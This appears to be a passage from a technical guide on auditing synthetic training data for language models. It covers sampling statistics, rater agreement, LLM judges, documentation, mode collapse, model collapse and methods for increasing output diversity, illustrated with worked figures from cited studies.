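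A second sample should come from the records the filters rejected. Suppose the filters removed 10,000 of 100,000 records. If 80 of 200 rejected records turn out to be good, the filters removed about 4,000 good records and 6,000 faulty ones. If 4 of 200 kept records are faulty, about 1,800 faulty records remain among the 90,000. Combining the two samples gives an estimate of the filters' recall, which is 6,000/7,800, or 77%. This estimate is rough because four faults in 200 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, which would put recall between 57% and 92%.

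Records that share a seed or a template often share faults too, so a sample full of related records contains less information than its size suggests. If the readers take m records from each seed, the sample is worth about as much as this number of unrelated records:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ measures how strongly faults are correlated within a seed, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.3, a sample of 200 records, ten from each of 20 seeds, has an n_eff of only 54. Taking one record per seed avoids the problem, but then a seed that produced many records counts no more than a seed that produced one.

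Wang and colleagues reviewed the Self-Instruct data by drawing 200 instructions at random and one worked example for each. Each instruction therefore counts equally in their result, however many examples it has. If instructions with several examples were better or worse than the others, the share of valid examples in the whole dataset would differ from the published figure.

### What 200 records can show

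One of the paper's authors read the 200 examples and answered three questions about each. The table adds the 95% interval for each share p, calculated as p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

| Check | Share that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% | 88% to 96% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% | 73% to 85% |
| The output is correct and acceptable | 58% | 51% to 65% |
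| All three | 54% | 47% to 61% |

The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that GPT-3 was good at inventing tasks but much worse at carrying them out. A developer who wanted to improve this corpus would therefore start with the answers. Wang and colleagues argued that most faulty examples could still help in training because they were in the right format or partly correct.

The interval accounts only for chance in which records were sampled. It doesn't account for the reader's mistakes, and no second person read these examples to catch them. The interval's width depends on the number of records read and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, provided the sample is a small part of it. Halving the width takes four times as many records.

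A sample without any faults is easy to overrate. If a share p of the corpus is faulty, the probability that n random records are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, which is close to 3/n. For 200 records it is 1.5%, so a corpus of 100,000 could still contain about 1,500 faulty records. The same formula gives the probability that a sample includes at least one example of a rare fault:

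| Records read | Highest fault rate if none are faulty | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 record in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

These figures assume that readers notice every fault in the sample. If they notice only 70%, finding no faults in a sample of 200 is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 2.1%.

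Reading a random sample works well for finding common faults, such as wrong answers. Developers need detectors for rare ones, such as a real patient's address that occurs once in 10,000 records, because a random sample will probably miss them.

Finding very few faults in a sample leaves nearly as much doubt about the true fault rate as finding none. In *MisleadQA*, readers confirmed one fault in 150 items (0.67%), but the 95% interval extends to about 3.7%.

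### A written rubric and two readers

Two people told only to look for "bad" records will count different things, so a rubric lists and defines each fault. *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of generated science problems, used a five-point pass-or-fail checklist that included correct format, an unambiguous answer and no text that looked memorised. Six doctoral students read half of the dataset and found faults in 0.4% of it. The team then screened the other half for the patterns they had found. This screening can't catch a new kind of fault, though any common kind should have turned up in the half that people read.

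Defining each type of mistake can greatly improve agreement between readers. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026) describes a system that generates conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health. Two readers checked the conversations for mistakes that practitioners warn about, such as giving too much information or leaving a question unanswered. Their agreement, measured as Cohen's κ, was 0.28. After they wrote a definition for each mistake, their agreement on a second set of conversations was 0.70.

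The correction for chance in Cohen's κ is essential when faults are rare. Chance agreement, p_e, depends on how many records each reader marks:

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a and b are the shares of records that each reader marks as faulty. Suppose each reader marks 10 of 200 records, and both mark four of the same records. They disagree on 12 records and agree on the other 188, or 94%, but they agree on only four of the 16 that at least one of them marked. With a and b at 0.05, chance agreement is 0.905, so κ is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37.

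Krippendorff's α uses the same idea and also works with more than two readers, rating scales and marked passages of text. For *DialogPII* (2026), two people marked the personal information in generated dialogues and reached an α of 0.87. One of them then settled the disagreements with a third person. This step improves the labels, while α shows how much readers would differ if others repeated the work.

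Careful readers can still disagree, because some qualities, such as whether a summary is good, have no single right answer. Banerjee and colleagues' two readers agreed on summaries only slightly more often than they would have by chance. For such qualities, an audit should report the range of opinion instead of one fault rate.

Reading can still reveal faults that a judge's scores miss. *SafeTalkCoach* compared six ways of generating the conversations. A judge scored five of them 3.00 out of 3 for coherence and the sixth 2.99. Human readers found mistake rates from 10% for the team's own system to 40% for one of its rivals. In 95% of the conversations from a single direct prompt, the parent missed an obvious opening to explain something. The team defined the mistakes and built one of the systems, so the comparison would be stronger with readers who didn't know which system wrote each dialogue.

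Audits are most useful early, when templates are easy to change. For *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), three people judged whether generated dialogues resembled plausible real ones. Agreement was 81% for a pilot batch of 100 dialogues, 89% for another 100 after the team refined its rules, and 91% to 93% for the final sets. With samples this small, the rise from 81% to 89% could be chance, but the rise from 81% to 91% in the largest final sample, which had 500 dialogues, probably isn't.

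### Reading risky records more often

An overall rate can hide a category with a much worse rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses data from a system that searches clinical notes for social circumstances such as unstable housing. The system agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 decisions, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The same can happen when a developer uses many templates, because one faulty template may account for most of the faults.

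Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the corpus into groups, called strata, and drawing at random from each. The readers can then take extra records from the groups where they expect faults, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Suppose a detector marks 10,000 of 100,000 records as risky, and people read 100 risky records and 100 others. They find 20 faults in the first group and 2 in the second. Pooling the two groups gives 22 faults in 200 records, or 11%, which is far too high because risky records make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the corpus. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

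fault rate = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.038, or 3.8%

Equivalently, each risky record in the sample represents 100 records in the corpus, and each of the others represents 900. The estimated total is 20 × 100 + 2 × 900, or 3,800 faulty records. The margin of error is about ±2.6 percentage points, much the same as for a simple random sample of 200. But this sample gives the developer 22 faulty records to learn from, while a simple random sample would contain only seven or eight.

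Checking extra items from small groups can also make the overall estimate worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The true accuracy was 80.5%. Over 5,000 simulated audits of 200 answers each, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when each group got checks in proportion to its size. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal shares were worse than not grouping at all. Most answers fell into one high-confidence group, and equal shares left too few checks for it.

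In theory, the best allocation gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by √[p(1 − p)], where p is the group's fault rate. Nobody knows p before the audit, but here the ideal allocation would have reduced the error only to 2.41 points. Proportional shares are therefore a sensible default for estimating an overall rate. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this method to work, because it only sorts the answers into groups, and the answers to check are drawn at random within each group.

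Researchers who use both kinds of sample need to report the results separately or weight them. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an audit of 500 claims that a script had labelled as verified. A simple screen picked out 22, and people read these and a random 120 of the other 478. The researchers kept the two groups separate because simply pooling them would overstate the error rate. They could also have combined the groups by counting each error among the 120 about four times (478/120) and each error among the 22 once.

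*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) shows that a small random sample gives only weak evidence of accuracy. Experts checked the 40 decisions where a model was least confident and 24 drawn at random from the rest. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the random ones. The researchers concluded that their labels were about as accurate as fully manual ones, but 24 correct decisions out of 24 are compatible with an error rate of almost 12% in the decisions they were drawn from.

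### Deciding in advance what passes

An audit can change a decision only if some result would stop the release. Developers should fix the sample size and the pass mark before reading, because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. For example, a developer might read 300 records and accept the corpus if at most two are faulty. A corpus with a fault rate of 0.5% would pass this test 81% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass 6% of the time. If 81% is too low or 6% is too high for the developer, they can read more records.

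The rule becomes much less reliable if a team that fails simply draws another sample. With three attempts, the corpus with a 2% fault rate would pass at least once about 17% of the time. After a failure, the team should change the template or the filter and then draw a fresh sample. It can't use the old sample to measure the repair, because it designed the repair around the faults in that sample.

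Different faults also need different limits. A stray heading might be tolerable in 2% of records, while one real person's medical details could justify stopping to search the whole corpus.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied the principle to an audit of models that grade essays. Before starting, the researchers decided how closely a model's continuation of a public essay had to match the original to count as memorised, and what result would demote a set of essays in their analysis. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay set they tested reached the threshold. The researchers reported that they had detected no copying, but did not claim this proved the models had never seen the essays.

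A fixed sample size can waste effort when a corpus is clearly bad after 50 records. But with ordinary statistics, it isn't safe to stop as soon as the numbers look convincing, because a running result fluctuates and will sometimes cross the threshold by chance. *Adaptive auditing* uses tests whose error guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops. Its program also chooses each record based on the results from earlier ones. On the clinical notes, the program learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and it needed fewer records than every alternative except one that was given those categories from the start.

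Some teams set a limit for each record instead of for the corpus. In *S-MARC* (2026), a project on spoken conversation, people review every generated sample. They reject any sample that scores below 70% of the maximum on the rubric, and the pipeline generates a replacement. The team keeps the rejected samples to improve its templates. This gives strong control over a small dataset, but it takes as much reading as a full check.

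### Checking a model's checks

When models do most of the checking, people can audit the models' decisions instead of the records. GPT-5.4 judged that roughly 10,000 identifiers were missing from the labels of Privacy Filter's benchmark. OpenAI's team had people review 100 of these decisions, and they agreed with all of them. If the 100 were drawn at random, up to about 3% of the decisions, or 300, could still be wrong. That many errors would lower the filter's corrected precision of 0.968 by only about 0.001.

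The check's design raises more doubt than its size. De Bourcy and colleagues don't say how they chose the 100 decisions, and the 3% limit holds only if they were chosen at random. The reviewers also knew GPT-5.4's decision when they marked whether they agreed, so they could easily accept a plausible mistake. Having reviewers label the text before they see the model's decision gives a more independent check.

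The perfect score also didn't indicate that people would agree with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time about identifiers the filter had missed, so each kind of verdict needs its own sample. The same applies to the investment memos, where people agreed with the script on 188 of 200 claims (94%) that it had marked as refuted. That rate doesn't measure how often the script marked false claims as verified.

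*Beyond Individual Personas* (Liu, Khaziev and colleagues, 2026) used models for two subtler judgements. Its system generates dialogues meant to reproduce the mix of user behaviour in a real corpus. One model labels each dialogue on 12 attributes, such as politeness and persistence. Another accepts or rejects rules about which labels go together, for example that users who issue commands tend to write short messages. Three members of the project rated 480 labelled dialogues and 480 decisions on rules, both split equally across four corpora and three models.

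The average rating was between 4.07 and 4.11 out of 5 for labels, depending on the model, and between 3.70 and 3.83 for decisions on rules. Agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.62 for labels and 0.55 for rules. The team attributes the lower figure for rules to their being more open-ended. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4 to check rules because it had the highest rating, but its lead over the next model, 3.83 against 3.76, is smaller than the spread reported for either score. These ratings support the claim that the labels are mostly reasonable, but they don't give an error rate, because a 4 could mean one wrong label in 12 or several doubtful ones.

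An error rate makes it possible to correct a judge's count. Let s be the share of valid records that the judge accepts, α_v the share of faulty records that it accepts, and q the share of all records that it accepts. Choi and colleagues use this formula for the true share of valid records:

θ = (q − α_v) / (s − α_v)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a corpus, and human checks show that it accepts 98% of valid records and 50% of faulty ones. Then θ, the valid share of the corpus, is (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%. About 17% of the corpus is therefore faulty, although the judge rejected only 10%, and about 9% of the records it accepted are faulty.

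People still have to read enough valid and faulty records to measure s and α_v. Choi and colleagues tested whether this takes less reading than an ordinary random audit, using 56 pairings in which one model judged another's answers to text questions. Only six pairings reduced the number of human labels needed, even under favourable assumptions, and none did in a second test with images. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model, where 100 human labels were as informative as 145 in a random audit. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but the method needed four times as many human labels as a random audit.

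This happens because GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 80% of the time but would find no errors. The important quantity is the gap between s and α_v. All the questions were multiple-choice, and free-form dialogues might give different results. A judge can still be useful as a filter, or for sorting records into strata for people to sample.

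### Faults that single records don't reveal

A reader who sees one dialogue at a time can't tell whether the corpus contains too many like it. Liu and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare user behaviour in generated and reference dialogues. Two samples of the reference dialogues differed by 0.026 on average. The best of seven existing generation methods differed from the reference by 0.234, and the team's own method by 0.177. An existing method might produce too many users who explore a subject and too few who make a brief request and leave, even though each dialogue is believable.

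Scoring dialogues one by one can favor the less realistic corpus. A judge gave the reference conversations an average of 6.92 and those from one existing method 8.69. Real users are often vague or abrupt, so a corpus in which every conversation is excellent does not represent them well. People who read records one at a time will also miss how similar the records are across the corpus, and some traits pass from the generator to the student without leaving any sign in the text that a person could notice.

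A reader who checks labels one at a time can find each choice defensible and miss a preference that runs through the whole corpus. Many developers use a version of UltraFeedback that reduces its separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and other qualities to one chosen and one rejected answer. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from this version with three other models. Two general-purpose scorers matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data matched them on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. This suggests that the labels tend to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, which may suit some assistants.

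A record can also be faulty because of where it came from. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that a training set for the model Soofi S included reworded questions from GPQA, a science test also used to evaluate the model. The developers built the set from the training portions of 25 public tests, but some of those tests have only one published portion, which happens to be labelled "train" or "validation". Each of these questions could pass any rubric, because the fault lay in the choice of source.

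### Faults found after release

UltraFeedback also contained a scoring error that its makers had missed. Argilla, a company that makes tools for reviewing data, found it while browsing the dataset with the highest-rated answers first and noticing that some were plainly bad. When the team displayed GPT-4's written comments beside the scores, they found very negative comments on answers scored 10, the top score. They identified hundreds of such cases, reported the error and soon narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples. The error had passed into the preference data for Zephyr, an open chat model. For its own model, Argilla switched to the separate ratings for each quality instead of the overall score.

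Sorting by score can't estimate a fault rate, but it puts the most influential records first, since a bad answer with a top score is likely to become the chosen one. An ordinary audit would probably have found this error too. Even if it affected only 1% of the records, a random sample of 200 would include at least one case 87% of the time. But readers would have had to compare the score with the comment to notice it, so the rubric should tell them to check each record's fields against each other. A program could also compare scores with comments across the whole corpus, with a judge rating how positive each comment is.

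A merged dataset inherits such faults from its sources. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its published preference data contained prompts from RewardBench, the test used to evaluate its models. The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a generated dataset in the mixture. The team removed the affected pairs and released the result as version 0.2. Measuring the effect of the overlap required training the models again. Models trained on the cleaned data did no worse overall and slightly better on safety and reasoning, so the overlap had not inflated the scores.

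### What the documentation should record

A dataset's documentation should let a stranger judge the corpus and trace a fault to its source. For generated supervision data, that takes more than a description of the contents:

- the generator and judge, with their exact versions, and the full text of the templates
- the source of the seeds, and which portion of each public dataset they came from
- each filter's version, threshold and number of removed records, in the order in which the filters ran
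- the distribution of topics, languages and user behaviour, which no sample of single records can convey
- the role of each part of a record, so that nobody trains on rejected answers by mistake
- the audits, including those that failed
- known faults and the versions they affect

The entry for an audit can be short, as in this invented example: "We drew 400 of 92,310 records at random after the last filter. Two readers who had not worked on the templates used rubric 3 and reached a κ of 0.71. They found 14 faulty records (3.5%, 95% interval 2.1% to 5.8%), of which 11 had wrong answers and 3 had unfinished sentences. We had set the limit at 5%." The interval extends above the limit, so a cautious user could decide to check more records.

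Documentation should also list the checks that the developers left out, so that later developers know what work remains. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that its makers searched for 13-word overlaps with three test sets and removed 48 records. It adds that they didn't examine other test sets thoroughly, and it advises users to check the data against their own test sets.

When someone finds a fault after release, the old data should keep its version number, because other teams have already trained on it. The Soofi S developers explained the cause of their error, withdrew the affected results and recalculated their averages without GPQA. They also removed the questions from all four affected tests, including three they had never used for evaluation, released the corrected dataset, and recorded the incident in the documentation of both the dataset and the model.

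## Loss of variety in generated data

People who check one record at a time can approve a corpus in which thousands of records tell almost the same story. Much of the literature calls this fault mode collapse. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured it by running each of five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times on each of four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker".

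### Why generators return to the same answers

A generator draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so the data contains many copies of likely answers and few of the others. If a prompt asks for a random city and one city has a probability of 0.6, about 600 of 1,000 records will name it, even if many other cities are equally valid answers. The most likely city can be a surprising one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered this question with Valparaíso, Chile.

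Preference training sharpens these differences. People who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. Under a standard form of preference training, the bias changes the model's probabilities like this:

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

P₀ and β have the same roles as in DPO, and α is the strength of the bias. Without bias, γ is 1 and only quality matters. If γ is 3 and three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training changes these to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

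*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since familiar wording is often easier to read.

Biased raters may not be the only cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual training goal, maximising the average reward, is enough to narrow a model's output. A model that always gives one good answer gets the same average reward as a model that alternates between ten equally good ones, so this goal gives no incentive to keep the other nine.

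Even a generator that picked every possible output equally often would repeat itself, because separate calls have no access to what earlier calls produced. If it could write 1,000 different exam questions, 1,000 calls would yield only about 632 of them. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) measured repetition in GPT-5-mini, which wrote five ideas in each of 200 separate calls. The share of ideas from the last 50 calls that closely matched one from the first 50 was 4% for sustainable packaging, 8.4% for writing prompts and 34% for exam questions.

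To find out why the stories feature lighthouses, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of their four models with public data. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels and about as rarely on the web. It appeared 52.7 times per million words in the stories used to train Olmo 3 after its general pretraining, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share of stories containing any of them rose from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning.

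Many of the other stories were fan fiction about copyrighted characters or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from such stories and towards the few harmless ones, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a developer can't predict what a generator will produce most often from what is common in its training data.

### Three measures of variety

The simplest measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams in a corpus divided by the total number. "I want to cancel my flight" and "I want to change my seat" contain ten two-word sequences, eight of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.8. A generator that repeats the same point in new words still scores well. Distinct-n also tends to fall as a corpus grows and common phrases recur, so comparisons are only fair between corpora of similar size.

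Average pairwise similarity instead measures how close records are in meaning. It is the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of records. For three records with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4. Researchers often subtract this from 1 to get an average distance, here 0.6, so that a higher number means more variety.

Average pairwise similarity can fail to reveal clusters. Suppose one corpus contains 50 copies each of two unrelated texts, and another contains 100 different texts, with a similarity of 0.49 between every pair. Both have an average similarity of about 0.49, although the first contains only two distinct texts.

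The Vendi score separates these cases by estimating an effective number of different items. A program arranges all the similarities in a square matrix, divides it by the number of records and calculates its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The score is:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score is 1 for two identical records and 2 for two unrelated ones. If their similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38. The corpus with two repeated texts scores 2, while the corpus of 100 different texts scores about 20. The score gives little weight to rare records. A corpus with 990 copies of one text and ten unrelated texts contains 11 kinds of record but scores only 1.08. Both the Vendi score and average similarity also depend on the embedding model.

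The measures can disagree sharply. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training. On creative writing, the finished reasoning model used more varied words than the base model but told more similar stories. A score similar to distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

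All three measures also count mistakes as variety, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated some comparisons using only correct answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained. On basic Python exercises, 38% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in wrong answers.

### What narrow data does to the student

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how the variety of generated data affects fine-tuning. For each of two tasks, they generated seven datasets that ranged from repetitive to varied. For answering questions about long texts, they made the data more repetitive by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. For completing short stories, they changed the number of topics the prompts could draw on. They fine-tuned student models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 30,000 records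 at each level of variety, then measured the loss on human-written test records.

More varied data lowered the loss in both tasks, but human data always did better than generated data. The generated questions were less varied than the human ones, which may explain the gap in that task. The generated stories were more varied than the human ones but also very different from them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between generated and human data, which is 0 when two distributions match, was at most 0.011 for the questions. For the stories, adding topics raised it from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied.

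The loss also penalises a good story in an unfamiliar style, so these results don't prove that the students wrote worse stories. They do suggest that developers should check whether a generated corpus varies in the same ways as real data.

Zhu and colleagues also mixed human and generated data. When they kept the dataset size fixed, replacing even 10% of the human records with generated ones raised the loss. Adding generated questions to only 2,204 human ones lowered the loss, although the 1-billion-parameter student got worse once generated questions made up about 80% of the data. Less varied additions helped that student more. Adding generated stories to 2,000 human ones gradually raised the loss.

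Training on narrow data also narrows the student's output. Karouzos and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 write 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. The table shows how each training stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
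|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The reasoning version, whose fine-tuning answers came mainly from two models, lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, leaving little for preference training to remove. The direct version started from the fine-tuned reasoning version but trained on records from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that using more sources helps, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. Switching off reasoning at inference didn't restore the variety.

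Less variety can come with better quality. A judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but a set of 16 stories had only as much variety as about 2.6 completely different ones, as measured by the Vendi score, down from 6.9. This may suit someone who wants one good story, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to use the student as the next generator.

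### Model collapse over repeated generations

Model collapse, unlike sameness within one corpus, develops over several rounds, as each model trains on text from the one before. Suppose 1% of records concern a rare disease and each round trains on 100 records drawn at random. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no record of the disease. If it contains none, and the next generator learns only from that sample, the disease will be missing from all later rounds. According to Zhu and colleagues, Shumailov and colleagues first observed model collapse in experiments where each new model trained only on its predecessor's output.

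The main reply is that developers can keep the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two ways of using the data in linear regression, where researchers can calculate the expected error exactly. If each round's data replaces the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. When new data is added to the earlier data instead, the i-th round contributes only 1/i² as much error as the first. The tenth model then has about 1.55 times the error of the first, and the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that of the first, however many rounds there are. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) develops the theory behind this limit.

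If every round uses only generated data, without the real records, the error grows without limit even when the amount of data increases each round. The growth is slow, roughly logarithmic in the number of rounds.

Other researchers are less confident that mixing in real data prevents collapse. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a mixture with only 1% generated data still led to collapse. *Position* (2025) quotes the view that adding real data doesn't generally solve the problem unless the generated share shrinks to almost zero.

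Part of this dispute is about definitions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as error that grows without limit, which excludes a permanent but bounded loss of quality that would still matter to a developer. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) partly supports both sides. In its analysis, enough real data prevents total collapse, but staying close to the first model requires exponentially less generated data than real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight new real data needs to prevent collapse when developers collect it in every round.

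These analyses use simplified models, whereas a supervision pipeline filters its output and usually starts from human seeds. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a paper from Meta, gives more direct evidence for a single round of pretraining. It compares models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on web text, generated text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. Training only on generated textbooks gave a clearly higher loss than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks gave a lower loss than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but with two thirds textbooks the loss stayed higher. The effect of generated text therefore depends on its source and its share of the data.

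### Raising the temperature

One way to increase variety is to raise the temperature, which makes the generator's choices less predictable. The program divides the model's scores by this number before converting them to probabilities. A value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely, including those that make no sense.

Raising the sampling temperature can shift more probability to bad tokens than to good alternatives. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, ten other good tokens share 0.05, and 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.05. At a temperature of 1.5, the most likely token's probability falls to 0.22. The combined probability of the ten good alternatives rises only to 0.07, while that of the bad tokens rises to 0.70. Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe this problem in their study of 14 models, whose probabilities typically have a sharp peak followed by a long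 tail of good and bad tokens.

Developers can cut off the tail, for example by keeping only the 50 most likely tokens. But the researchers found good and bad tokens mixed together in the ranking, so a cut-off strict enough to exclude the bad tokens also removes good ones. The losses multiply over a text. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten steps, only 11% of the good texts remain possible. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. Some services also don't let customers change the temperature, as Lingo and Chhajer found with GPT-5-mini.

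### Personas, grids and several generators

Templates can also add variety by using personas or an attribute grid, which lists values for features such as topic, tone and length for a program to combine.

There is fairly good evidence that varying the subjects helps. Zhu and colleagues found that student models had a lower loss when stories came from more topics, and Luo and colleagues found that computer agents succeeded less often when requests came from three domains instead of ten. There is less evidence that personas alone help. Banerjee and colleagues gave each conversation a persona, but the generator still reused a few stock patterns. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar repetition with more complex story prompts. Personas can also introduce stereotypes.

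A grid varies only the attributes it lists. If the program draws every combination equally often, rare kinds of requests appear as often as common ones. This helps cover unusual cases but makes the corpus less representative of what users ask for.

Using several generators helps if their outputs follow different patterns. The recovery in Olmo 3's direct version is consistent with this. However, the lighthouse stories came from models by four organisations, and nearly all the favourite words appeared in all four models' output, so mixing those generators would still produce many lighthouse stories.

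Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found a similar limit when they had models rephrase a sentence 50 times in a row. If the model always chose the most likely token, the sentence soon entered a short cycle, such as switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more versions. Some sentences still repeated when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns rephrasing them, so repeatedly rewriting a pipeline's records won't always produce new versions.

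### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution gives a typical range of jokes. The prompt can also ask for answers below a chosen probability, which increases variety further.

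In *Verbalized Sampling*, the average embedding distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Much of the increase came from asking for several answers at once, since a plain list of five, without probabilities, reached 18.3 for poems and 58.8 for jokes. The basic method also lowered quality scores somewhat, especially with smaller generators, but variants that added reasoning or spread the request over several turns mostly avoided that loss.

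The researchers also tested how each method affects student models. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, another model wrote the solutions, and three student models trained on the results. The table shows their average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the questions | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | Qwen 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
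| Baseline | 27.2 | 30.5 | 40.7 |
| One question per call | 26.1 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| List of five | 30.5 | 31.0 | 42.1 |
| Five with probabilities | 32.7 | 33.6 | 45.5 |
| Five with probabilities, over several turns | 34.8 | 34.9 | 45.0 |

Two of the three students scored below the baseline when trained on questions written one at a time. Adding probabilities to the list improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points. More variety came with higher accuracy here, probably because a separate, capable model solved the questions, so unusual questions didn't necessarily get wrong answers.

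*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts doubt on the value of the probabilities. It compared prompts that asked for all possible answers to simple questions, with and without probabilities, and measured coverage of the valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% without them and 93.8% with them. Asking for a list is therefore a sensible first step, and developers can test whether probabilities help on their own task.

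Verbalized sampling can also make simulated users more realistic. When models played people being asked to donate to a charity, it brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. The simulated people resisted and changed their minds more often, but their language was still more complex than real people's.

### Keeping a memory across batches

Dynamic Context Evolution, Lingo and Chhajer's method, gives each new call some information about earlier ones. It has three parts:

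- The generator estimates how likely another model would be to have the same idea, and the program discards ideas rated at 10% or more.
- The program stores an embedding of every accepted idea and rejects new ones with a cosine similarity above 0.85 to any of them.
- Each new prompt lists the ten latest ideas, overused subjects and neglected categories. It also includes one of four rotating instructions, such as imagining how someone from another industry would approach the task.

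The share of late ideas that repeated early ones fell to 0% in all three subjects. This was almost guaranteed, because the program had already rejected everything above the similarity limit used to count repeats. Removing near-duplicates without the other two parts also gave 0%.

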